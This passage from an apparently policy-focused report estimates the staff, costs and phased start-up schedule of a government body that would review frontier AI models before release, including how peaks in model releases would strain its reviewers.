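- evaluators spend 60% of their time on reviews and the rest on building new tests, training and leave.

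The average number of reviews open at once is the number of releases multiplied by the length of a review, as a share of the year:

30 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5

These reviews occupy 49 people on an average day. Since evaluators spend only 60% of their time on reviews, the body needs 49 ÷ 0.6, or about 82 evaluators. If every review took 60 days, the longest period under the American AI Security Act, the body would need about 164.

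A senior evaluator at the British institute costs roughly $200,000 a year, including pension. At that rate, the 82 evaluators cost $16.4 million a year, compared with $82 million at Thomas's figure of $1 million each. The table also assumes five inspectors for each of six developers, 40 researchers, and one lawyer, security officer or administrator for every three technical staff. It assumes 1,000 advanced chips rented all year at $3 an hour each.

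| Item | People | Cost at government pay | Cost at $1 million for technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 82 | $16.4 million | $82.0 million |
| Inspectors | 30 | $6.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Researchers | 40 | $8.0 million | $40.0 million |
| Legal, security and administration | 51 | $10.2 million | $10.2 million |
| Computing | – | $26.3 million | $26.3 million |
| Total | 203 | $66.9 million | $188.5 million |

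Neither total includes offices or a secure building. The cheaper version is within reach of what Britain already spends, since Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million ($88 million). CAISI's $10 million would not even pay for the 82 evaluators.

A good compromise between the two columns is to pay 20 technical leads $1 million each and everyone else $200,000. This would bring the total to about $83 million, only $16 million more than the cheaper version. The leads would design the hardest tests and judge ambiguous results, while less experienced staff would run most of the experiments. Some colleagues would resent earning a fifth as much, and a few would leave, but that is easier to manage than having nobody who can tell whether a developer's explanation is correct.

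The computing bill is the least certain figure. Developers usually let evaluators use closed models on the developers' own computers, which costs the body nothing. The body needs its own chips for open-weight models, research, and tests that a developer must not watch. A single evaluation at extremely high reasoning effort, like the one in July, could use up a good part of the budget.

### Why the average misleads

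A body with 82 evaluators normally has about 49 of them available for reviews, enough for two full teams of 20 and part of a third. However, releases do not arrive at a steady rate. If they came at random and independently of each other, the number of open reviews would follow a Poisson distribution. Three or more reviews would then be open about 45% of the time, so the body would be short of people for almost half the year. Five or more would be open about 10% of the time, which is more than the body could staff even if all 82 evaluators dropped everything else.

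In practice developers watch each other and often release competing models within days, which makes the peaks worse. September 2026 was a good example.

| Model | Developer | Released or announced | Start of a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | 2 August |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September, to selected customers | 4 August |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | 23 August |
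| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | by 29 September | by 30 August |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 30 September, with restricted access | 31 August |

If each review had started 30 days before its model's release, all five would have been open together on 31 August and 1 September, and they would have needed 100 evaluators. The release dates of two other models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and xAI's Grok 4.7, are less certain. If both also came out in September, seven reviews would have overlapped, and the body would have needed 140 evaluators. With 82, each team would have had fewer than 12 members, even with nobody on holiday in August.

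Hiring 140 evaluators to cover such a month would be wasteful, because on an average day fewer than 50 would have a review to work on. The body could instead train its inspectors and researchers to join reviews. In the example it has 152 technical staff, just enough for seven teams. But if they all joined reviews, nobody would be inspecting the developers in the weeks when they were hurrying to finish their models, which is when a control is most likely to fail. The body should therefore reassign researchers first, and inspectors only if it still needs more people.

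It would be better to reduce the peak workload. Developers could give the body 60 days' notice of a planned release, so that it could start preparing tests before the model was finished. One team might review Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 together if the two models shared most of their training and safeguards. A developer with several models in the queue could choose which went first. If there were still too many models to review at once, the body would start with the most dangerous, and the others could be released to vetted users while awaiting review.

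In a month like this, OpenAI's proposed rule on missed deadlines would also let developers release models without review. Developers could overwhelm the reviewer without coordinating, just by competing as they do now.

### How long a new body takes to open

| Body | Founding decision | Opened | Next important step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting oversight board (PCAOB) | July 2002 | April 2003, after 9 months | Regular inspections in 2004 |
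| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 2010 | July 2011, after 12 months | First director and supervision of non-banks in January 2012, after about 18 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | November 2023, after about 6 months | First published test results in May 2024, after about 13 months |

The PCAOB's opening date is the day the Securities and Exchange Commission declared it ready to carry out its duties. The British institute's starting date is the day the government announced the task force that became the institute. The institute opened soonest, partly because it needed no statute and had no power over anyone.

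Both American bodies had trouble getting a leader in place. The PCAOB's first chair, William Webster, resigned within three weeks of his appointment, before the board had held a meeting, because he had led the audit committee of a company accused of fraud. The Senate would not confirm a director for the consumer bureau. The bureau took over supervising large banks on time, with many staff from existing regulators, but it could not supervise payday lenders and other non-banks until President Obama appointed Richard Cordray without a Senate vote. An AI law should name an acting head, perhaps the senior career official of the existing institute, who can use all the body's powers until a permanent head takes office.

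Hiring takes a long time even at an established agency. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, lost about a third of its staff after Trump returned to office. In June 2026 the Homeland Security Secretary estimated that CISA needed around 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. By September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance. A new AI body would compete for some of the same people.

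These precedents suggest that the body should have two years to reach full size but start useful work much earlier. The staff numbers below are from the same illustrative example.

| Time after the law passes | Staff | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 40, mostly from the existing institute | Receives incident reports, issues short stop orders, and tests one model at a time |
| Months 7–12 | 100 | Puts inspectors in the largest developers and reviews up to two models at once |
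| Months 13–18 | 150 | Conducts compulsory reviews of the models likely to be most dangerous |
| Months 19–24 | 203 | Reviews every covered release and has a plan for peaks |

The power to issue a short stop order should come first because it needs the fewest people. A few officials with the right to receive incident reports could have acted on OpenAI's alarm of 27 June without 82 evaluators or a finished set of standards.

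Staff pay for the first year would be about $14 million at $200,000 a head, with computing costs on top. A levy cannot supply this money at the start, because the body must first identify the companies and bill them. The government should lend the body its first year's budget and recover the loan from the levy later. Otherwise the body would have to ask developers for voluntary contributions while deciding which of them to inspect first.

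The law should set the dates when reviews become compulsory. If the duty began only when the body declared itself ready, a government that disliked the law could delay reviews indefinitely by leaving posts empty. The law could let the body's head postpone a stage once, by up to six months, after publishing the number of vacancies and the reasons for them. If the body was still short of staff after that, it would review fewer models, starting with the most dangerous.
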